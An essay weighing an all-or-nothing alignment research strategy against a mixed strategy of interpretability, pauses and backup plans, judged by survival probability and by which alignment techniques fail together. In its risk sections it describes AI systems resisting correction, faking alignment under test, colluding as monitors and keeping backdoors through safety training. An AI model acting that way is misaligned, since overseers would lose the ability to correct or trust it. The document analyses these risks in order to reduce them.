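# All-or-nothing alignment research or a mixed strategy: which gives the better chance of surviving advanced AI

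## The two strategies and who defends them

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches and then exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think such a system could kill humanity or permanently take control from it, and the heads of several of those companies accept that this is possible. The outcome depends heavily on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so.

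People who take the danger from advanced AI seriously disagree about how to spend limited money, talent and time on it. Some would put everything into solving alignment outright, while others would spread the effort over several measures in the hope that some work. A natural way to compare the two strategies is by survival probability, the chance that humanity avoids extinction or permanent loss of control caused by AI. Some writers prefer its log-odds, a rescaled version of the same number.

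### Why a misaligned superintelligence might be fatal

The argument starts from how developers make modern AI models. They train a large neural network on enormous amounts of data, adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model ends up with whatever goals that training happened to produce. A model that pursues the intended goal and one that scores well because doing so serves a different goal can behave identically during training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless.

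Human supervisors ought to catch the difference, but this gets harder as the system becomes more capable. Anthropic compares the problem to chess. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but people checking a superintelligence's work would be like a novice trying to spot a grandmaster's, with little hope of success.

A system with a slightly wrong goal can be dangerous without any malice toward people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, and a system can't pursue its goal once its operators switch it off. So a capable system has a reason to gather resources and resist correction, almost whatever its goal is. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the system is also far better than any human at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, people would probably lose a conflict with it.

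There may be no second attempt at aligning advanced AI, because a failure could leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers, by contrast, can usually study a collapsed bridge and build a better one. Earlier tests may not give a warning, because a misaligned system that recognises a test but is still too weak to overpower humans does best by behaving well until it is stronger. Anthropic concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

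Every step here is open to dispute, and Anthropic itself allowed that its picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded". The "no second attempt" step depends especially on the assumption that AI passes quickly from being correctable to being unbeatable. If capability grows gradually, weaker systems should fail first, in ways that people survive and can study. Systems of roughly human ability might also be safe enough to do much of the alignment research for their successors. That intermediate stage might last only months, but a very large number of automated researchers could accomplish a great deal in that time. Much of the disagreement over strategy is about whether this stage will exist and how long it will last.

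### What each strategy consists of

All-or-nothing alignment research puts all effort into one full solution to alignment and prepares nothing for the case that it fails. A mixed strategy divides effort among alignment research, interpretability, coordinated pauses and backup plans. (The term has nothing to do here with the randomised strategies of game theory.)

Both strategies include alignment research. Much of it today consists of training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards those they rate highly. Researchers also look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge, for instance by having other AI systems help check it. In a mixed strategy, partial progress on such methods is useful because other measures may cover what they miss.

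Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic hopes it will allow something like a "code review", in which auditors read a network as a programmer reads a suspicious program and find the unsafe parts or rule them out. Its main attraction is that it might distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one when both pass every behavioural test.

In a coordinated pause, several developers or states together halt or slow frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, to give safety research time to catch up. If one company stops alone, the pause is not coordinated, and the company's rivals may overtake it.

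A backup plan, or contingency plan, is a measure prepared in case the main approach fails. One example is a computing environment secure enough to hold a misaligned system somewhat more capable than people. Another is an agreed procedure for stopping training everywhere if evidence accumulates that nobody can solve alignment.

Defenders of concentration argue that everything on this list except a full solution would fail against a superintelligence. Such a system may think in concepts that no human can follow, so developers who insist on systems people can understand will build weaker ones and lose to those who don't. Pauses end, or somebody breaks them. Containment requires people to outthink something smarter than they are. If all this is right, money spent on lesser measures is wasted.

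But the lesser measures may only have to hold against a slightly superhuman system for long enough that it does useful alignment work, rather than against an arbitrarily powerful one. This is a good reply only if development is gradual, so the argument about speed also affects how to divide the research budget.

The pure all-or-nothing strategy is more an extreme case than a programme anyone has published. The nearest real example is probably the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit that spent years on the mathematical theory of aligned agents before campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development.

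### How the choice arose

The case for spreading effort predates the deep pessimism that its defenders now have to answer. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, started from the fact that nobody knows what future AI will look like. If it resembles present systems, experiments on those systems should transfer. For instance, a future system that learns from rewards will probably find even cleverer ways to game them than present systems do. If future AI is different, researchers need to derive safety properties from first principles. Researchers also differ over whether to specify a safety concept directly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and over whether to build one unified agent or many separate modules that check each other. Krakovna advised having different teams work under different assumptions, so that at least one team is likely to be right.

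Krakovna called MIRI's research "somewhat controversial" but valued it because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. By her argument, a diversified field has good reason to support a group that is not itself diversified. However, her portfolio contains only research, and her argument does not by itself show that it should also include pauses or backup plans.

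People began to discuss delay when some of them doubted that research of any kind would finish in time. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described the situation as "incredibly grim" and said that hope lay in some unknown miracle. In a post that year, *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, Grant Demaree supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive soon, that alignment research is nowhere near ready, and that the first AGI anyone can build will therefore be misaligned. He argues that people could still speed up the research and slow down AI development.

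Demaree illustrates the effect of more research funding with numbers he admits are invented. If the world spends $100 million a year on alignment and progress grows with the square root of spending, raising the budget to $2 billion would multiply progress by √20, or about 4.5, so five years of work would achieve what would otherwise take 22. The result is very sensitive to the square root assumption. With a fourth root, those five years would achieve less than eleven years' worth of progress at the original budget. Demaree would not rely on money alone.

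Delay is hard, on his account, because many groups are building AI, none is far ahead, and ideas spread quickly among them. When one group can deploy AGI the others will not be far behind, and a single deployment is enough for catastrophe. He proposes five ways to gain time:

- persuade OpenAI, which he took to be full of people who want to do the right thing;
- persuade the United States government to tighten export controls, which can cover technical data as well as hardware;
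- convince leading researchers not to deploy a system that they believe to be misaligned;
- turn public opinion against AGI research;
- have the United States commit itself to diplomatic, economic and even military action against those who break agreed research norms.

Readers of the post doubted that this would work. One thought that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Another pointed out that restraint at a few laboratories helps little while everyone else keeps publishing ideas, and that scarce hardware would push researchers towards more efficient methods. These objections concern feasibility and don't challenge the proposal's reasoning that if research will be late, either it has to move faster or the deadline has to be pushed back. The post is still useful as a clear statement of that choice, but Demaree has since added a note that it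 predates ChatGPT and that he no longer endorses it.

Demaree also wanted to find out whether the pessimists were right, since most of his measures for delay have serious drawbacks and would do harm if alignment turned out to be manageable. Anthropic's "portfolio approach" rests on the same uncertainty and distinguishes scenarios by how hard safety turns out to be. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it, and the company expects its research to matter most here. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the right course is not to build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and warn others. It also describes a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world halts AI progress while it puts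 its collective effort into safety research.

So the portfolio includes a kind of backup plan, although it is unclear what would trigger it. Anthropic says that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that developers should act as though they might be in one until they have sufficient evidence otherwise. It is hard to decide how much evidence is sufficient, and the essay sets no threshold.

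Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a different argument for the mixed strategy. He distinguishes a plan from a playbook. People need a plan when failure is the default and success requires several specific things to go right, as in starting a company. A playbook is a set of plays, each of which improves the odds somewhat even if people neglect the others. His plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI companies, and information security to prevent the theft of dangerous models. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns significant equity in the company, which matters most for his argument about careful AI companies.

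The playbook depends on Karnofsky's estimate that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even without surprising new insights or growth in the field, a chance that modest improvements could raise. Someone who puts that chance near zero will see the playbook as modest improvements to a hopeless position and will ask for a plan instead.

### One researcher, one organisation, the whole field

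Much of the argument over these strategies conflates three decisions: what one researcher should work on, what one organisation should do, and how the field should divide its effort.

A single researcher usually does well to specialise. Karnofsky suggests that for most people personal fit is a reasonable way to choose among the plays. If a hundred researchers each spend a career on one idea, the field as a whole can still be thoroughly mixed, provided that their ideas differ. Having each of them split the week among four subjects would nominally divide the field's effort the same way, but possibly nobody would know any of the four well enough to advance it.

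A company can run a well-balanced set of safety projects and still lower the probability of survival if its presence speeds up everyone else by enough. In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak finds the company's essay unpersuasive because it leaves out the incentives of founders, funders and employees to accelerate, and doesn't discuss how rival laboratories will respond. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a harsher critique, whose author claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), replies to this sort of charge with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company attracts staff by adopting good practices, which its competitors then copy. He admits that being ahead also accelerates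 the field.

Nobody directs the field as a whole. The separate decisions of grant-makers, companies, universities and governments determine how effort is divided, which is why Krakovna addressed part of her advice to grant-makers and suggested a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter. Some measures, such as a coordinated pause, are possible only at the level of the field, because an individual researcher cannot carry out even a small part of them. The choice between all-or-nothing research and a mixed strategy is mainly a choice for the field, so an argument that one person or institute should concentrate on one approach does not settle it.

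### The position in late 2026

The largest developers now publicly favour at least part of the mixed strategy. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some training. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These steps fall short of supporting a full stop, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practice Anthropic holds up for others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

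## Theory: survival probability as the yardstick

The simplest way to choose between the two strategies is to estimate the probability of survival under each and pick the strategy with the higher one. If all-or-nothing research gives a 20% chance of survival and a mixed strategy gives 25%, the mixed strategy is better, even though it will probably fail too.

This criterion is close to maxipok, a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts both extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of a misaligned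 superintelligence that takes over but conserves humans, much as people have conserved giant pandas. That outcome would not be OK, even though humanity would still exist.

Survival probability is narrower than maxipok because it counts only catastrophes caused by AI, not others such as nuclear war or a permanent human dictatorship.

Both rules need estimates that are hard to get. One reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same paper, complains that people don't even know whether slowing AI down or pressing on would reduce the risk. That may be true, but any criterion that depends on results has the same problem.

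### Counting in log-odds

In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a different unit in a post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. By then he thought humanity's chances of survival were so close to zero that doubling them would make no visible difference. He suggested that people instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, measured by the log-odds of survival. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) reports hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

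The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds from −4.595 to −3.892, a gain of 0.70. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% increases the log-odds from 0 to 0.04. Both changes save humanity in one more case out of a hundred, but the first is nearly 18 times as large when measured in log-odds.

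Measuring progress in log-odds is partly a way to keep people motivated, but it also has an advantage when a long effort depends on many contributions. Yudkowsky counts in bits, and one bit doubles the odds. Suppose humanity starts at a 1% chance of survival and five projects each double the odds. The probability climbs to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9% and then 24.4%. The last project adds more than ten percentage points and the first only one, yet they could have come in any order with the same result. In log-odds, each contributes one bit. This assumes that the projects' effects on the odds multiply, which may not be true.

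### When the two measures disagree

If each strategy has a single probability of survival, probability and log-odds rank the strategies the same way, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises. But someone who is unsure how AI will develop has several probabilities for each strategy, one for each model of the world they take seriously, and needs to average them.

Suppose this person gives equal credence to two models. In one, AI becomes superhuman suddenly and lesser measures are nearly useless. In the other, it improves gradually and they help a good deal. The survival probabilities here are invented:

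| Strategy | Sudden progress | Gradual progress | Average probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing research | 4% | 50% | 27% | −1.59 |
| Mixed strategy | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | −2.09 |

The mixed strategy gives a higher average probability of survival but lower average log-odds than all-or-nothing research. If progress is sudden, all-or-nothing research leads by only three percentage points, but both probabilities are so close to zero that the difference in log-odds is 1.42. The mixed strategy's ten-point lead under gradual progress is a difference of only 0.41.

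Anyone who cares about survival should choose by average probability. Out of 200 worlds in this position, 100 of each kind, all-or-nothing research would save 54 and the mixed strategy would save 61. Average log-odds favors all-or-nothing research, despite the seven fewer worlds saved, because it scores better in the cases that are nearly hopeless anyway.

Averaging log-odds has other problems. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so if someone gives any credence to a model on which a strategy has no chance, that strategy loses, however well it does on every other model. Averaging can also make information look harmful. A plan with a 2.5% chance of success has log-odds of −3.66. Suppose its supporters could run a test that would reveal the true chance to be either 1% or 4%, with equal probability. The average log-odds after the test are −3.89, so people who maximise this number would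 rather not run it, even if it is free. That is a bad policy when so much depends on finding out which model is right.

A defender of log-odds could compare humanity to a gambler who turns down a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. The bet has a positive expected return, but a bankrupt gambler can't make any more bets. Similarly, while the chances of survival are low and there is still time, people may do best by making gains that later work can build on. I think this argument isn't enough to justify averaging log-odds, but it is a decent reason to use them to judge the next step.

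Humanity eventually either survives or doesn't, so a sequence of steps is only as good as the probability of survival it ends with. It is safest to average the probabilities across the rival models before converting to log-odds, if they are converted at all.

### Acting as if a plan will work

Someone in a desperate position may reason that their plan works only if alignment is easy, but that everyone dies anyway if it isn't, so they may as well assume it is. Much of Yudkowsky's post warns against this. People who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. They make another each time they meet an unpleasant fact, and the probabilities multiply. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 1 in 125.

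Yudkowsky also thinks such plans usually do harm and draw people away from more realistic work. If humanity survives, he expects it will be because something turned out easier than anyone had predicted and people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation were ready to take advantage of it.

People who argue that we are "dead anyway" treat a small chance of survival as zero, so they overlook how much a risky plan could reduce it. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a plan would raise it to 30% if some assumption holds but lower it to 8% otherwise. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being true, the plan gains one percentage point on average from the good case and loses 1.9 from the bad one, a net loss of 0.9 points. Researchers can reasonably give extra attention to the cases where their work would make a difference, as long as they remember how unlikely those cases are and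 how much the plan would lower the chance of survival in all the others.

All-or-nothing research is especially prone to this mistake. Its advocates may say that only a full solution can save anyone, and conclude that the field should act as though one were within reach. But if lesser measures are only probably useless, abandoning them gives up some chance of survival. Defenders of the mixed strategy can make the same mistake by assuming that AI will progress gradually because their backup plans are hopeless if it doesn't.

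Ladish accepts the goal of maximising log-odds but finds talk of dying demotivating. He prefers a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, "playing to your outs". A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game and plays to benefit if one turns up. Ladish doesn't want people to bet on one clever scheme, and he admits that he knows of no outs. So playing to them may mean spending most of one's time searching for alignment methods, talented researchers or policies that would buy time. He also thinks it is legitimate to start work on something that any successful plan would need, even if the other parts of the plan will probably never be in place.

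Readers of Ladish's post objected that a card player can often list all her outs, whereas nobody can do this for AI. People who play to the outs they know about may ruin others they haven't noticed. Another reader imagined a hundred people following the advice separately and working against each other. These objections are fair, and they count against concentration more than against diversification. If nobody knows which approaches will work, the field should avoid abandoning most of them. An individual can still follow Ladish's advice and specialise.

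### Rash acts

If survival outweighs everything else, people could justify almost anything that slightly raises its probability. This is a real danger because people are already discussing drastic measures. Demaree's list of ways to gain time, for example, included military action by the United States against those who break research norms.

One of Ladish's readers pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish agreed the concern was legitimate, but replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This reply isn't very reassuring, since Aum still killed people with nerve gas, and governments are much more competent.

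Yudkowsky answers that extreme and unethical acts wouldn't save the world. He says that people who lie to keep the public calm, or to raise money, destroy the trust they'll need if a chance to cooperate ever appears. He thinks people who tend to see only the immediate benefits of robbing a bank for charity should stop calculating consequences and rely on ordinary moral intuition. One can also keep moral limits without claiming that breaking them always backfires. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, cares a great deal about long-term consequences but denies that people should always maximise the good by any means. On this view, one first rules out morally unacceptable plans and then ranks the rest by the probability of survival.

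The comparison also has to include any other existential risks that a strategy changes, not only the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. For example, if military threats lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by three percentage points but added four points of risk from a nuclear war that ends civilisation, they would make survival less likely overall, although they would look like an improvement if only AI catastrophes were counted. Including these other risks counts against a pause that depends on military threats, and equally against a laboratory that provokes a war by racing to build an aligned superintelligence and impose it on everyone else. It counts much less against an agreed pause or an ordinary research programme.

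### Whether survival is enough

MacAskill and Assadi mainly object that maxipok ignores how good the future is once humanity has avoided catastrophe. They imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Anyone who follows maxipok should support the government, even though it would lower expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, counting a good future as 1 and extinction as 0.

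MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. For an action x and a baseline b, the total change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, here +0.01. The second is the change in the quality of the future, here −0.05. Maxipok gives the right answer only when the quality term is small or favours the same action as the first term.

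Bostrom had a reason for neglecting quality. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, in which case the best thing anyone can do is make the very good ones more likely. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid finding out.

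They consider two other defences of the same assumption. One is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. But suffering seems to have no lower limit, and if so, futures could vary enormously in how bad they are. The other is that the best uses of resources are perhaps a thousand times better than nearly all the rest, so anything short of the best is worth almost nothing. Even then, different groups might control different shares of the universe, and the total value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

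Another possible defence of maxipok is that only catastrophes have permanent effects and everything else fades with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and they think some permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that if only the end of human-originating civilisation had lasting effects, AI takeover would not count as a catastrophe, because the AI would continue that civilisation. People who want to justify alignment research can hardly accept this conclusion.

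A better reply, from a commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok*, is that most lasting changes that move the future away from the best outcomes might leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those changes would then be existential catastrophes themselves. This defends much of maxipok, but not a yardstick that counts only extinction and loss of control to AI, because a permanent human dictatorship with perfectly aligned AI would still count as survival.

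Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the value of the future as the probability of surviving multiplied by how well humanity flourishes if it does. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while guaranteeing the best future for those who survive would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as guaranteeing survival. However, these figures measure the size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to make progress on, and claims only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

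Some futures could be worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that space colonisation, by humans or by misaligned AI, might produce suffering on a cosmic scale, a danger researchers call an s-risk. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, is particularly worried about a "near miss", in which developers get alignment almost right. An AI that didn't value minds would have little reason to create many of them, but one that valued minds and had a single important detail wrong might create vast numbers of beings that suffer. If so, some progress in alignment could make the future worse unless researchers went on to make much more progress.

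### What would change the choice

An objection to judging strategies by survival probability matters here only if it affects one strategy more than the other. For example, if every surviving future is worth a tenth of the best possible future, both strategies lose nine tenths of their value and their ranking stays the same.

In the invented example, the mixed strategy led by 30.5% to 27%. If we also count the quality of the futures each strategy produces, the mixed strategy stays ahead as long as its futures are worth at least 89% as much as those from all-or-nothing research. A pause that led to a world government like MacAskill and Assadi's, with its 5% loss, would not reverse the result, but one with a 15% loss would. So the objection is strongest against a pause that requires permanent, centralised control. It may support a temporary pause, since MacAskill and Assadi list international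 agreements that delay advanced AI among the ways to improve the long-term future. They also recommend that major treaties include clauses requiring governments to renew them.

All-or-nothing research has its own problem with quality, because developers who solve alignment may still have bad goals. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make the faults in those values permanent. A field that had worked only on the technical problem would have done nothing about who controls the solution. A mixed strategy as defined here doesn't automatically address this either, but a pause would at least give people time to do so.

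The ranking is easier to overturn if some futures are worse than extinction. The mixed strategy's 3.5-point lead would disappear if it also added one percentage point of risk of a future more than 3.5 times as bad as a good future is good. The mixed strategy might well produce more near misses, because it relies on partial progress in alignment. But if all-or-nothing research fell just short, nobody would have a prepared way to stop the result. The measures that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* considers most robust include promoting coordination and designing AI to be less prone to near misses or destructive conflict. Someone mainly concerned with suffering would therefore also want a mixture, but would choose a different one and would not judge it by survival.

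## Theory: when one bet beats several

Investors spread their money mainly to avoid large losses. Someone who puts all her savings into one company may double them or lose everything, while someone who buys shares in fifty similar companies will probably end up near the average. Diversifying makes the result less variable but doesn't raise the average return. Most people want less variation because losing their savings would hurt more than doubling them would help.

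This reason for diversifying does not apply when the goal is survival, because survival is a single yes-or-no outcome. A strategy that gives a 20% chance of survival through five approaches is no safer than one that gives the same 20% through one. Dividing effort helps only if it raises the chance that something works, which depends on how much each approach gains from extra effort and how often the approaches fail together.

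### When one success is enough

Suppose that several approaches could each prevent a catastrophe without help from the others. The catastrophe then happens only if all of them fail. An approach that works with probability p₁ fails with probability 1 − p₁. If the approaches are independent, so that the failure of one tells us nothing about the rest, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. The probability that at least one works is therefore

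P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In another invented example, all-or-nothing research succeeds with probability 20%. The mixed strategy has four parts: alignment research with a 10% chance of success, coordinated pauses with 8%, interpretability with 6% and backup plans with 2%. All four fail with probability 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.763, so the mixed strategy succeeds with probability 23.7%. It is more likely to succeed than all-or-nothing research, even though its best part is only half as likely to work.

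The four chances add up to 26%, but the chance that at least one approach works is lower. In some cases more than one would work, and the extra successes don't improve the chance of survival. For the same reason, dividing effort would reduce the overall chance if each programme's chance were simply proportional to its effort. Four programmes with a quarter of the effort would each have a 5% chance, for a total of 18.5% rather than 20%. Buying four similar shares instead of one doesn't lower an investor's average return, but here dividing the effort lowers the chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. It helps only when the smaller programmes keep more than a proportional share of the original chance.

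The formula may also overstate the mixed strategy's chances, because some parts of the strategy can't succeed alone. Interpretability might reveal that a model is deceptive, but someone would still have to fix the model or stop using it. A pause mainly multiplies what research can achieve. So the 8% for pauses has to mean something like the chance that a pause turns failure into success, and people who estimate such chances separately can easily count the same success twice.

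### Returns to effort

How much a programme's chance of success falls when it is made smaller depends on the returns to effort. When returns diminish, each extra researcher or dollar adds less than the one before. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how to divide resources among charitable projects, considers a funder with two projects that have identical diminishing returns. She should split her money equally, because the second half of her budget would do less in a project that already has the first half. If returns increase, she should put everything into one project. Returns often increase when a project has high start-up costs or a minimum useful size.

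The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the mixed strategy devotes half its effort to alignment research, and the other three parts keep their chances of 8%, 6% and 2%. The total then depends on how the chance of solving alignment grows with effort:

| Chance of solving alignment grows with | Alignment research at half effort | Mixed strategy in total |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of effort | 14.1% | 27.2% |
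| Effort | 10% | 23.7% |
| The square of effort | 5% | 19.5% |
| Nothing below full effort | 0% | 15.2% |

All-or-nothing research gives a 20% chance of survival in every row, so it does worse than the mixed strategy in the first two rows and better in the last two. The mixed strategy is better as long as its alignment research has at least a 5.6% chance of success, a little over a quarter of the 20% that full effort would give.

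Alignment research may well have a threshold, because half a theory of how to aim an AI system at a goal may be useless, and a research group may need a certain size before it achieves anything. Other parts of a mixed strategy can have thresholds too. A pause that leaves out one leading developer might accomplish very little, and a field that spreads its funding over twenty measures might give none of them enough to work.

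However, research usually shows diminishing returns, because people solve the easier problems first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that progress in an area with many separate problems grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of resources produces about the same gain. He supports this with data from several fields, including drug approvals, and treats the rule as a good first approximation, much like Moore's law.

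Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar result if alignment is one big problem of unknown difficulty rather than many small ones. Suppose that solving it will take between 1,000 and 64,000 researcher-years, with an equal chance of falling in each of the six doublings in that range. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 raises it by the same amount but takes 32 times as much additional work. The problem is still all-or-nothing, since doing 99% of the necessary work achieves nothing, but expected returns diminish because nobody knows how much work is needed. A reader of *Concave and convex altruism* makes the same point about projects of uncertain cost.

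So a threshold favours concentration mainly when people have a good idea of where it is and can only just reach it. If the field in this example had 1,500 researcher-years, it would have about a 10% chance of solving alignment if it used them all for that, and no chance if it diverted half to something else. If it had 30,000, diverting half would lower its chance from about 82% by the same 17 points, and the diverted effort might well gain more than that elsewhere.

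Assumptions that may be false also cause diminishing returns. If a line of research can succeed only when future AI resembles present systems, and there is a 40% chance that it will, more funding cannot raise the research's chance of success above 40%. This is the strongest part of Krakovna's argument for having teams work under different assumptions.

When a project needs many contributions before it does much good, people have to coordinate to concentrate on it. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten people choosing among ten projects, where a contribution does little good unless the others choose the same project. The usual advice to give wherever the next dollar does the most good won't help them, because a single dollar does almost nothing in any of the ten. Nobody directs the field of AI safety, so it could fail to concentrate on one approach even if everyone in it agreed that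 it should.

### Approaches that fail together

The 23.7% figure depends on the four parts being independent, which they probably aren't. If AI went from harmless to vastly superhuman within days, for example, it might defeat interpretability, pauses and backup plans alike. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes several safeguards fail together.

To see the effect, let c be the probability of a condition that defeats all four parts of the mixed strategy, and keep their overall chances of success at 10%, 8%, 6% and 2%. Since none of them ever works when the condition is present, each must do better when it is absent, with a chance of pᵢ/(1 − c). If they are otherwise independent, the total is

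P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p₁/(1 − c))…(1 − p₄/(1 − c))].

With c = 0.3, the common cause is absent in 70% of cases, and at least one part works in 32.6% of those, so the mixed strategy succeeds with probability 22.8%. With c = 0.7, the common cause is absent in 30% of cases, and at least one part works in 63.5% of those, so the probability of success is 19.0%. The mixed strategy does worse than all-or-nothing research once c exceeds about 0.65.

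A 30% risk of total failure lowers the result by less than one percentage point because the original estimates already allow for the common cause. Adding it to the model only bunches the successes into fewer cases. Someone who forgot the common cause when making those estimates would have to multiply the 23.7% by 0.7, leaving 16.6%. But they would probably have forgotten it when estimating the chances of all-or-nothing research too. If it defeats that research as well, the 20% falls to 14% and the mixed strategy still wins. The possibility that everything fails at once is therefore a reason to concentrate only if the favoured approach is less exposed to the common cause than the others.

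Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, try to work out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They start from defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that people stay safe if some of them fail. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure is much worse than ten independent ones with a 10% chance each, since all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if the ten always fail together, the chance of disaster is 10%, and the single technique is ten times safer.

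Dung and Mai examine seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF);
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI model takes the place of the human raters and follows written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor;
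- AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner;
- representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress it;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own to pursue;
- iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the results, and repeats the process.

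They compare these with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system. AI may become extremely capable or advance in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. AI systems meant to check each other may collude. A model may develop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in many other situations. Judging an answer may be hardly easier than producing one. Finally, a model may generalise badly, behaving well in training but dangerously elsewhere.

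This gives 49 pairs of technique and condition. Dung and Mai judged each pair by reasoning about how the technique works and drawing on published research, without running experiments or estimating probabilities. For instance, they conclude that RLHF is vulnerable to very high capability because people can't accurately rate answers they don't understand, but that it isn't vulnerable to collusion because the ratings come from people. In the table below, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

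| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
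| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| IDA | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to adopt, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so using all three is closer to making one bet than three. Dung and Mai say they share these weaknesses because all three modify a model that has already learned most of its abilities and rely on someone being able to judge its answers. They also cite an experiment in which RLHF, training on examples of good answers and adversarial training together failed to remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions.

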